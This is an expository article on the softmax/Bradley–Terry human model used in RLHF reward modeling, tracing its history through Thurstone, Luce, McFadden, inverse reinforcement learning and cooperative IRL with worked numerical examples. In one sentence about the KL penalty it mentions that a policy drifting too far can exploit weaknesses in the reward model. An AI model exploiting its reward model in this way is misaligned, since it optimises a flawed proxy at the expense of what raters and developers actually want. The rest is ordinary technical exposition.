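# Boltzmann rationality and the Bradley–Terry model: the human model behind RLHF

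## Models of human choice, 1927–1974

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network learns from the comparisons to score any response. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. The score estimates reward, a number for how good a response is by the standard people apply when comparing responses.

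Nobody observes the reward directly. The data only record which of two responses to a prompt someone chose. Inferring rewards from these choices requires an assumption about how people choose, called a human model. If people always chose the better response, a choice would show which was better but not by how much. If they chose at random, it would show nothing. The usual human model lies between these extremes and assumes that people choose the better option more often, with a probability that depends exponentially on reward. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed this rule between 1927 and 1974 for tasks such as grading handwriting and forecasting how commuters would travel.

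Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the RLHF pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples so that it follows instructions. People called raters then choose between responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. Raters compare responses because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. They describe the usual way to build a reward model, which is to replace a pretrained language model's output layer with a part that produces a single score. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty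 with weight λ, the KL weight, keeps the policy near its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### The formula

Let a person face several options with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. The standard human model gives the probability of choosing option i as

P(i) = exp(β rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β rⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. In machine learning this is the softmax function. As a description of people it goes by the name Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, after a formula of the same shape in statistical physics. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly reward differences govern the choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the person takes the best option every time.

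With only two options, A and B, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(A)):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the rewards are equal. Setting β = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, the form that reward-model training uses.

Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1. At β = 1 the exponential term is exp(−1), about 0.37, so the person picks A with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. At β = 2 the term falls to about 0.135 and the probability rises to 88%. Each one-unit increase in the product of β and the reward gap multiplies the odds in favor of A by about 2.72.

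The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues say that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. In RLHF, raters compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added for each prompt without changing any probability. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

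The data also cannot separate β from the scale of the reward. The 88% above came from a gap of 1 at β = 2, but a gap of 2 at β = 1 gives the same figure. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. In *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, Koyejo makes the related point that utility, the economists' term for reward, has no natural scale in these models, so anyone comparing datasets has to impose one. Fixing β at 1 is one such convention. Under it, careful raters who choose the better response 88% of the time produce a fitted gap twice as large as hurried raters who choose it 73% of the time, even though both groups compared the same two responses. Since λ weighs reward against drift from the starting model, training on the hurried raters' data will also change the policy less unless the developer adjusts λ.

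### Fitting rewards to choices

The standard fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the rewards that make the observed picks most probable. If raters compare one pair 100 times and pick A 73 times, the probability of that record for a reward gap g is proportional to σ(g)⁷³ × (1 − σ(g))²⁷. This is largest when σ(g) equals the observed share, 0.73, so the estimate is g = ln(73/27), or 0.99. If A had won 88 times, the estimate would be 1.99. If A had won all 100, there would be no finite estimate, because a larger gap always makes a perfect record more probable.

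Language-model data look different. A given pair may come up only once, so the developer cannot estimate a separate gap for each. The reward model has parameters that apply to all responses, and training adjusts them to maximize

Σ log σ(r(chosen response) − r(rejected response))

over all the comparisons. The slope of each term is one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual pick. A pick that the model expected with probability 73% pushes the gap with a force of 0.27, and a pick it expected with probability 5% pushes with a force of 0.95. Surprising choices pull hardest, though never with a force above 1.

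Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the problem becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden noted that the log likelihood in this case is strictly concave, so it has a single peak that an efficient program can find. A neural network's reward is not linear in its parameters, so a single peak is not guaranteed. Developers train the network by stochastic gradient descent, in small steps on batches of comparisons.

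The model can also be tested against data. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps add up to 2 and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. This prediction follows from giving each response one number, and people's actual choices need not match it.

### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens, English compositions and children's drawings. He started from the observation that the same person, judging the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. To explain this, he supposed that each specimen produces a momentary impression, which he called a "discriminal process", that fluctuates around a typical value. The observer picks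 whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer two specimens are on the scale, the more often their order reverses, so the share of judgments going each way indicates how far apart they are.

Thurstone took the impressions to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write S₁ and S₂ for the typical values of two specimens, d₁ and d₂ for the spread of their impressions, and ρ for the correlation between the two fluctuations. His law is then

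S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ d₁d₂)

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed share of judgments. For a share of 73% it is 0.61.

The full law cannot be solved if each pair of specimens has its own correlation, because every new observation adds an unknown. If all pairs share one correlation, n specimens give n(n − 1)/2 equations in 2n − 1 unknowns, so at least five specimens are needed, which give ten equations in nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore described a series of simplifications. The last, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes all the spreads equal. The law then reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂, measured in units of the common spread, and a 73% share means a distance of 0.87.

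He warned that the assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test." RLHF makes the same assumption whenever it applies the Bradley–Terry formula with one β to every comparison. Some pairs of responses are surely harder to judge than others. Two long technical arguments may differ greatly in quality and still split the raters, and a model with a single noise level will fit that split as a small difference in reward.

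In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone wrote that the proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments", with no objective standard of correctness behind them. There is a right answer to which of two weights is heavier, but not to which of two handwriting samples is better. He later used the method for social values, including the relative seriousness of criminal offenses, work he recalled in *The Measurement of Value*. A scale made this way shows where a set of judges placed things, but the method can't determine whether they placed them well.

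The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 (the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s, for tournaments). It gives each competitor a positive strength p and takes the probability that i beats j to be

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r), the win probability becomes the logistic formula above. Chess Elo ratings use the same curve in different units, so a reward gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points.

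### Luce's choice axiom

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from a condition on observable choices, the choice axiom, without assuming hidden impressions. Roughly, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only choices, they will still pick tea twice as often as coffee when milk is also available. This property is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

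Apart from a technical condition that no probability is zero, the axiom is enough to produce the whole rule. Pick any option z as a yardstick, and let v(a) be the odds of choosing a over z when only those two are available. By the axiom, the odds of a against z are still v(a) in any larger set, so the probability of a is v(a) times the probability of z. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the probability of z at 1 divided by the sum of all the v's. Hence

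P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

and taking logarithms of the v's as rewards gives the softmax rule. (If z is not in the set, add it. The axiom ensures that the odds among the others do not move.)

This derivation uses choices from sets of every size, which real data seldom include. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) observe that the classical results cover cases where either all possible choice sets or all pairs are available. For pairs, the relevant condition is the product rule, under which the odds around a cycle of three options multiply to 1. This rule generalizes the earlier example of 73%, 73% and 88%. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that actual datasets typically contain neither every set nor every pair. A preference dataset for a language model has only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

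Luce knew that his choice axiom and Thurstone's Case V make virtually identical predictions for pairs. His book has a table showing this, as Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. The axiom fits Thurstone's picture of fluctuating impressions exactly if the difference between two impressions follows a logistic rather than a normal distribution. That left open which distribution the impressions themselves would have to follow.

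### McFadden and Gumbel noise

McFadden brought the formula into economics. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* circulated as a Berkeley working paper in November 1972 and was published in 1974. Economists had good tools for modeling how much of something people buy but poor ones for modeling choices between distinct options, such as taking the car or the bus. In his 1976 survey, McFadden recalled that the problem of analyzing decisions on highway routes had prompted his work, and that he had written a program to fit the model as early as 1965. He won the 2000 economics prize largely for the work that followed. The committee's report, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), acknowledges that similar formulas were already in use, but McFadden's derivation from the assumption that people maximize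 their utility was new.

The derivation starts by writing the utility of option i as

Uᵢ = vᵢ + εᵢ

where vᵢ is the part that the analyst can account for, from travel time and cost for instance, and εᵢ is everything else. The person simply takes the option with the highest U. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, lists the further assumptions: the ε's are independent across options and across people, and they all follow the same extreme-value distribution. This is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that a Gumbel term falls below x is exp(−e^(−βx)).

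Fix option i and suppose that its noise term takes the value t. Option i wins if every rival j has a noise term below t + vᵢ − vⱼ. Because the terms are independent, the probability of this is a product of Gumbel probabilities, one for each rival, and the product of exponentials collapses into a single exponential:

exp(−e^(−βt) × Σ e^(β(vⱼ − vᵢ))), with the sum over the rivals

It remains to average over t, whose density is β e^(−βt) exp(−e^(−βt)). The last factor of the density has the same form as the terms in the product, and it supplies the missing entry for option i itself, so the sum now covers all the options. Call this full sum K and substitute u = e^(−βt). The average becomes the integral of exp(−uK) for u from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Written out,

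1/K = exp(β vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β vⱼ)

and this is the softmax rule. The coefficient β now has a concrete meaning, since the standard deviation of each noise term is about 1.28/β. The Academy's report notes the limiting case: as β goes to infinity the noise vanishes, and the textbook consumer who always takes the best option returns.

With two options, only the difference between the noise terms matters. As Rodríguez notes in *The Conditional Logit Model*, the difference between two extreme-value terms follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Normal noise instead gives Thurstone's formula, also called the probit model. The table below shows the probability of picking the better option under each model, with the spread of the normal noise set so that the two columns agree at a gap of 1.

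| Reward gap | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Normal (Thurstone, Case V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Over most of the range, it would take a great many comparisons to tell the logistic and normal models apart, but they differ more on how often a much worse option wins. At a reward gap of 5, this happens about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 1,000 under the normal model. A careless click in favor of a plainly worse response therefore distorts a logistic fit less. The penalty for such a click grows roughly in proportion to the reward gap under the logistic model, and with the square of the gap under the normal model.

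Thurstone wrote that shapes other than the normal curve might be tried, and that a test to settle the matter would be a fundamental discovery. Yellott remarks that if Thurstone had tried the Gumbel distribution, he would in effect have found Luce's axiom three decades early. Economists had a more practical reason to prefer Gumbel noise, since with normal noise the choice probabilities have no convenient closed form for more than two options. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden judged the general normal model impractical for standard fitting programs beyond four options.

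Yellott also proved that if people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs, Gumbel noise is the only noise of Thurstone's type that agrees with Luce's axiom. For pairs alone, other distributions also reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. This matters for any method that learns from pairs, because one cannot infer from a perfect fit to pairwise choices how the same people would choose among three or more options.

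### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the formula concerns choices among more than two options. The economist Gerard Debreu raised it in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and it became famous as an example about buses. Suppose half the commuters in a town drive to work and half take the bus, and all the buses are red. The bus company then paints half its fleet blue. The blue buses run at the same times and charge the same fare as the red ones. The car and the red bus were equally popular, so the formula gives them equal rewards, and the blue bus must have the same reward as the red one. The formula therefore predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. The share who drive would fall from one half to one third, even though only the color of some buses has changed.

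Intuitively, the drivers should keep driving and the bus riders should split evenly between the two colors, giving shares of 1/2 for the car, 1/4 for the red bus and 1/4 for the blue bus. *Nested logit models*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL, derives these shares by treating the two buses as near-duplicates. McFadden's survey has a similar example with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color, where the plausible shares are 1/2 for the pony and 1/4 for each bicycle.

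The error comes from assuming that the noise terms are independent. A commuter who dislikes the red bus for a reason the analyst cannot see, such as a long walk to the stop, will dislike the blue bus for the same reason. The two buses should therefore share most of their noise, but the derivation draws each bus's noise independently. Adding a blue bus then gives bus travel a second chance to rank first.

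Economists soon found ways to fix this problem. The nested logit model groups similar options and lets their noise be correlated. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the share of commuters who drive as 1/(1 + 2^m), where m runs from 1, for buses with entirely separate noise, down to 0, for buses that are perfect substitutes. The share is 1/3 at m = 1 and approaches 1/2 as m approaches 0. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and returned to normally distributed noise, with correlations between options. This restored the correlation term that Thurstone had dropped to simplify his arithmetic.

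IIA survived because it is useful as well as restrictive. Under IIA, an option's score does not depend on the other options available. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes from the University of Chicago, explains that an analyst can therefore estimate how much people value each characteristic of existing goods and then predict demand for a good that nobody has yet sold. McFadden used choice models in this way to forecast ridership on the Bay Area's BART trains before the system existed. A reward model relies on the same property when it scores a response that no rater has seen, and researchers now study how IIA affects trained models.

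### Error or disagreement

The bus story can arise even when each person's choices fit the softmax rule closely and respect IIA. Suppose half the commuters strongly prefer driving, half strongly prefer the bus, and nobody cares about color. The drivers nearly always drive, and the bus riders choose a color at random. The combined shares are 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each color of bus. No single set of rewards can produce both these shares and the even split between car and bus before the repainting, so a population of softmax choosers does not generally follow the softmax rule as a whole. Later work by McFadden and Kenneth Train, cited in the Academy's report, showed that mixtures of softmax choosers can approximate any well-behaved random-utility model as closely as one likes.

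The Academy's report contrasts two explanations of the randomness in the formula. In psychology, following Thurstone and Luce, choice itself is random, so the same person facing the same options may choose differently next time. McFadden treated each person's choice as determined, but random to an analyst who cannot see everything about the person or the options, including how tastes differ. Looking back in Access Magazine, he described how a distribution of tastes across people leads to predictable probabilities of choice.

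In 1927, Thurstone described both individual and group judgments. His Case I concerns one observer who judges the same pair many times, and his Case II concerns a group whose members each judge it once. He extended the equation from the individual to the group by assuming that the group's impressions are also normally distributed. He thought this assumption was safe for handwriting, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

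One person who draws a new utility function for every choice produces the same choice probabilities as a population of people with fixed utility functions from which the experimenter picks one person at random. McFadden called the two cases "formally equivalent". Researchers can tell them apart only if the same person answers the same question again. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons, a rater who sees the pair twice gives the same answer both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, when all the variation is error, and every time when it is all disagreement between raters. Two different raters agree 61% of the time in either case, so the rate of agreement between raters cannot distinguish error from disagreement. Pooling data across individuals hides the difference completely, and Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications do this.

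If 73 of every 100 trips go by train, a transport planner needs the same number of seats whether every traveler wavers or 73 travelers have made up their minds. The distinction matters in RLHF because the fitted reward becomes a training target. If 73% of raters pick response A over response B, the fitted reward gap is 0.99 whether the other 27% made mistakes or preferred B. A policy that always produces A gives those raters the response they prefer in the first case, but in the second it gives more than a quarter of its users the response they like less.

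## The noisily rational human in inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, 2000–2017

Twentieth-century psychologists and economists mostly modeled one choice at a time, but people often make a sequence of choices in which each one affects the next. A driver who takes the bridge, for example, can no longer take the tunnel. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such behavior, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and computes good behavior. IRL needs a human model for the same reason that pairwise comparisons do. In 2007 and 2008, two papers brought the softmax rule into IRL, but they applied it to different things and reached it by different arguments.

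### Rewards that fit perfect behavior

IRL usually describes behavior as a Markov decision process. A person in some state, such as a position on a road map, picks an action that leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. The reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A perfect decision maker always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

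Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for a demonstrator who behaves optimally. If the demonstrator takes action a in state s, then Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every alternative b, and any reward function that satisfies all of these inequalities is a candidate. Far too many reward functions qualify, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it satisfies every inequality as a tie and is consistent with any behavior.

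Excluding the zero reward does not remove the ambiguity. If someone keeps moving among a few places, a large reward at any one of them might explain the pattern. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different behavior in states the demonstrator never visited. A machine would most need the inferred reward in those states.

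Ng and Russell dealt with the surplus of candidate rewards by using heuristics that pick the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. Mario Martin's lecture slides on the method explain that the first heuristic maximizes the difference between the best action and the second best. A linear program can find this reward efficiently. However, the heuristic assumes a wide gap between the two actions, and nothing in the data shows that the demonstrator's action was much better than the next one.

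Real demonstrators also make mistakes. Suppose a driver misses her exit once in a hundred trips. If the model assumes she always takes the best action, that one trip has probability zero under every reward that makes taking the exit strictly better, including her actual reward. A few more such mistakes may leave only degenerate rewards. A model that allows for error avoids this problem and also gives a reason to reject the zero reward.

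### A softmax on each action

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability. They start with a prior distribution over reward functions and treat the demonstrator's actions as evidence. The human model that links the two is the softmax rule, with Q-values in the place of rewards:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

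They write β as α and describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They justify the exponential form briefly, saying that it makes better actions more likely and is "easy to reason with". They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than explore, and that the policy stays the same over time.

A small example shows how the model changes the inference. Suppose a person passes the same junction four times and turns left three times, and there are three candidate reward functions. Under the first, left has a Q-value of 2 and right a Q-value of 1. The second reverses these values, and the third is zero everywhere. If people choose perfectly, only the zero reward fits the record, because each of the others gives at least one observed turn a probability of zero. With β = 1, the first reward gives the record a probability of 0.73³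 × 0.27, or 0.105. The second gives 0.014, and the zero reward, under which every turn is a coin toss, gives 0.0625. With equal priors, the first reward has a posterior probability of 58%, the zero reward 34% and the second 8%. If the person keeps turning left three times in four, then after 16 passes the first reward is eight times as probable as the zero reward, because an indifferent person would be less likely to favour left so consistently.

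The result is a distribution over rewards, but a machine needs a single policy to act. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function under that distribution has the smallest expected loss. They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their method, in which the demonstrator is optimal, the whole policy is known and the prior favors rewards near zero.

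They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated expert. One was a learning algorithm stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were substantially closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither expert was built to make softmax errors, and the short-sighted one erred systematically, so the result shows that allowing for some error is better than allowing for none, but not that the exponential form is right.

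### A softmax on whole paths

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the softmax to complete paths. They started from a problem in imitation learning and cited neither Luce nor McFadden.

Suppose that a path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f, where f lists the path's feature totals, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and θ lists the unknown weights. If a machine's driving has the same average feature totals as the demonstrator's, it earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this fact in 2004 to imitate people without knowing their exact reward. But many different mixtures of paths produce the same averages, and their method provided no basis for choosing among them.

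Ziebart and colleagues chose among the mixtures by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The principle is to pick, from all the distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy, because any other would build in something that the facts do not support. Here the facts are the demonstrator's average feature totals, f̃. The problem is to choose path probabilities P(ζ) that maximize

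−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1, where each sum runs over all paths ζ.

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Let θ hold the multipliers for the features and let μ be the multiplier for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(ζ), and using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

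P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

This is the softmax rule with whole paths as the options, so two paths with equal rewards are equally probable. The multipliers that enforce the constraints act as the reward weights.

To find θ, the method maximizes the likelihood of the observed paths. The slope of the average log likelihood is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or the demonstrator's average features minus the model's. Take a driver with two routes, one of which uses a highway, who picks the highway on 73 of 100 trips. At θ = 0 the model expects the highway half the time, so the slope is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 and the highway's weight goes up. The slope reaches zero at θ = 0.99, which is also the Bradley–Terry estimate for 73 wins in 100.

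The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, making it impossible to list them all, so Ziebart and colleagues used a two-pass calculation instead. The first pass works backward from the destination to find how much probability lies beyond each junction. The second works forward from the start to find how often the driver would use each road under the model.

### Three roads from A to B

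The action model and the path model can give different probabilities even in very simple cases. Ziebart and colleagues drew three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 begin with the same step and then fork, while path 3 leaves A separately. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver at A chooses between two actions whose best continuations are equally good, and takes each half the time. Path 3 therefore gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. For the return trip, the action model gives the same three roads different probabilities.

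The path model can also be written one action at a time, which makes the source of the disagreement plain. Gleave and Toyer derive the required values. In place of the value of the best continuation, the model uses a "soft" value,

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

where Q now adds the reward for the current step to the discounted soft value of the next state. If each path is worth r, the fork between paths 1 and 2 has a soft value of r + ln 2, about 0.69 more than either path alone. A softmax on r + 0.69 against r sends two thirds of the traffic toward the fork, and it then splits evenly. A driver in the path model acts as if having more ways to continue were itself worth something.

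Ziebart and colleagues considered the 50–25–25 split a defect because, in the action model, a path's probability depends on where the forks fall as well as on its reward, so the best path need not be the most probable. The red bus and blue bus example makes it less clear that the split is wrong. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most people would expect half the drivers to take path 3, and the path model makes the mistake Debreu objected to by giving each path a third. If the three paths share little beyond one block at the start, thirds are more plausible. Neither model takes into account how similar the paths are. The action model handles near-duplicates correctly only because they often happen to share their first turns.

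The path model also handles chance poorly. The derivation above applies when each action has one definite result. For actions with random results, Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its chance events, assuming that randomness has little effect on behavior. Gleave and Toyer show that this version predicts risk-seeking. For example, if people choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, the sure reward has weight e¹, or 2.7, and the gamble has weight 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰, or 15.7. The model therefore predicts that people will gamble 85% of the time, although the gamble is worth only 0.5 on average. Ziebart later replaced the entropy of whole paths with "causal" entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own actions. That version predicts that people will gamble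 38% of the time.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path, including miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end.

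| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Softmax on actions, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Softmax on actions, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Softmax on paths | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-margin method looks for weights under which the observed route beats every other by a clear margin, and it has no model of error. The path model did best on both measures, with statistically significant differences. But most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs from data. Moving the softmax from actions to paths added only 1 to 1.5 percentage points of matched distance. The path model's advantage was clearer in the probabilities it gave to actual trips, where its average log probability was −6.85, against −7.91 for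 the action model. That is a factor of nearly three in probability per trip if the logarithms are natural.

These scores measure how well a model predicts routes, which is a weaker test than checking whether it has recovered the drivers' reward. Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers and called it their collective utility function. If some drivers hated left turns and others did not mind them, the fitted weights would reflect a mild shared dislike, and the model would treat the remaining differences as randomness. They also considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths for each trip, which sped up the calculation. In a softmax model, each path's probability depends on which other paths are included, so this restriction is also part of the human model.

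### From ambiguity to error

The maximum-entropy derivation starts from average feature totals and a rule for choosing among distributions that fit them, without assuming anything about how drivers think. Ziebart and colleagues write that the chosen distribution "does not exhibit any additional preferences beyond matching feature expectations". Its randomness represents what the modeler does not know. The derivation would be the same even if a driver followed a strict plan every day for reasons missing from the 22 features. McFadden had treated the randomness in his own model in much the same way.

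Researchers soon used the same formula to describe human mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues recommended their approach as a principled way to handle noisy and imperfect behavior. Gleave and Toyer's tutorial describes a demonstrator who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomizing between actions, which lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The two readings lead to the same equations when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because maximizing entropy under the constraints gives the same θ as maximizing the likelihood of softmax behavior.

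When the reward is a neural network, there are no fixed features to match. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the entropy justification then no longer holds, although the method still appears to work well in practice. The remaining justification is maximum likelihood under the assumption that people choose paths with probabilities exponential in reward. That assumption needs evidence about people, which a derivation from what the modeler doesn't know can't supply.

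### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The demonstrators in all this work act as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that this is the wrong assumption for a machine meant to help someone. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher of coffee-making, because a good teacher would also show where the spare supplies are and what to do when the pot has been left on the hot plate.

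"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) defined a game with two players, a human and a machine. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ from the start, while the machine has only a prior distribution over its possible values and learns more from what the human does. If the machine infers that the human wants coffee, it aims for the human to get coffee, rather than wanting coffee for itself. Researchers now often call such games assistance games.

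General games in which two players hold private information are extremely hard to solve. This one is easier, because θ is the only thing hidden from either player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning its current probability distribution over θ. The belief is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic: once the machine has it, the rest of the history is of no further use. The machine updates it by Bayes' rule, so that

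new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(human's action | θ)

The last factor is the human model, and the machine learns about θ from the human only through it. The model could be a perfect expert, Ramachandran and Amir's softmax over actions, or Ziebart's softmax over paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat each of these as one fixed policy that the human might follow, though the game doesn't require any of them, and they treat IRL as the machine's best response to that policy.

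They then proved that demonstrating like an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the machine assumes the human will do so. The proof uses a game in which each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The machine watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

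Suppose that θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. A machine that assumes expert behavior, and began with all values of θ equally likely, concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the machine concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.1 from the machine's.

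Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, below 51/92. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behavior because doing so benefits them.

Modeling the human with a softmax does not fix the problem if she still considers only her own move. At θ = 0.49 her three options are worth 1.02, 1 and 0.98, so with β = 1 she picks each about a third of the time, and her choice gives the machine almost no information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) applies the softmax to Q-values that include the machine's later response. If the machine responds as before,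 the options are worth 46.9, 51 and 45.1, and with β = 1 she makes one of each with 98% probability. The softmax rule does not specify what the person takes into account, so the same rule with the same β can produce very different behavior.

### Evidence on teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested instructive demonstrations in a grid world. The machine used Ziebart's algorithm to infer rewards from a demonstrated path, then moved around the grid on its own. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, paths chosen to teach led to better inferences than expert paths on every measure. Expert paths went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the machine learned little about the rest of the map. Teaching paths also visited the other rewarding areas.

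In a follow-up, they varied the β that the machine attributed to the human, and the machine did best at an intermediate value. At β = 0, it treats every path as random and learns nothing. At a very high β, it expects the human to take the single best path, so it cannot tell apart the many rewards that share that best path. Assuming some noise helps because it lets the machine distinguish rewards that make a path barely the best from rewards that make it the best by far.

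Malik and colleagues simulated a person and a machine preparing a meal together. The machine is not told whether the person wants a sandwich or soup. In the optimal solution, someone who wants soup starts with tomatoes, which only the soup needs, and someone who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. A machine that expects the person to teach it infers from the pause that they don't want soup, whereas one that assumed the person was ignoring it would treat the pause as a mistake, because waiting wastes time.

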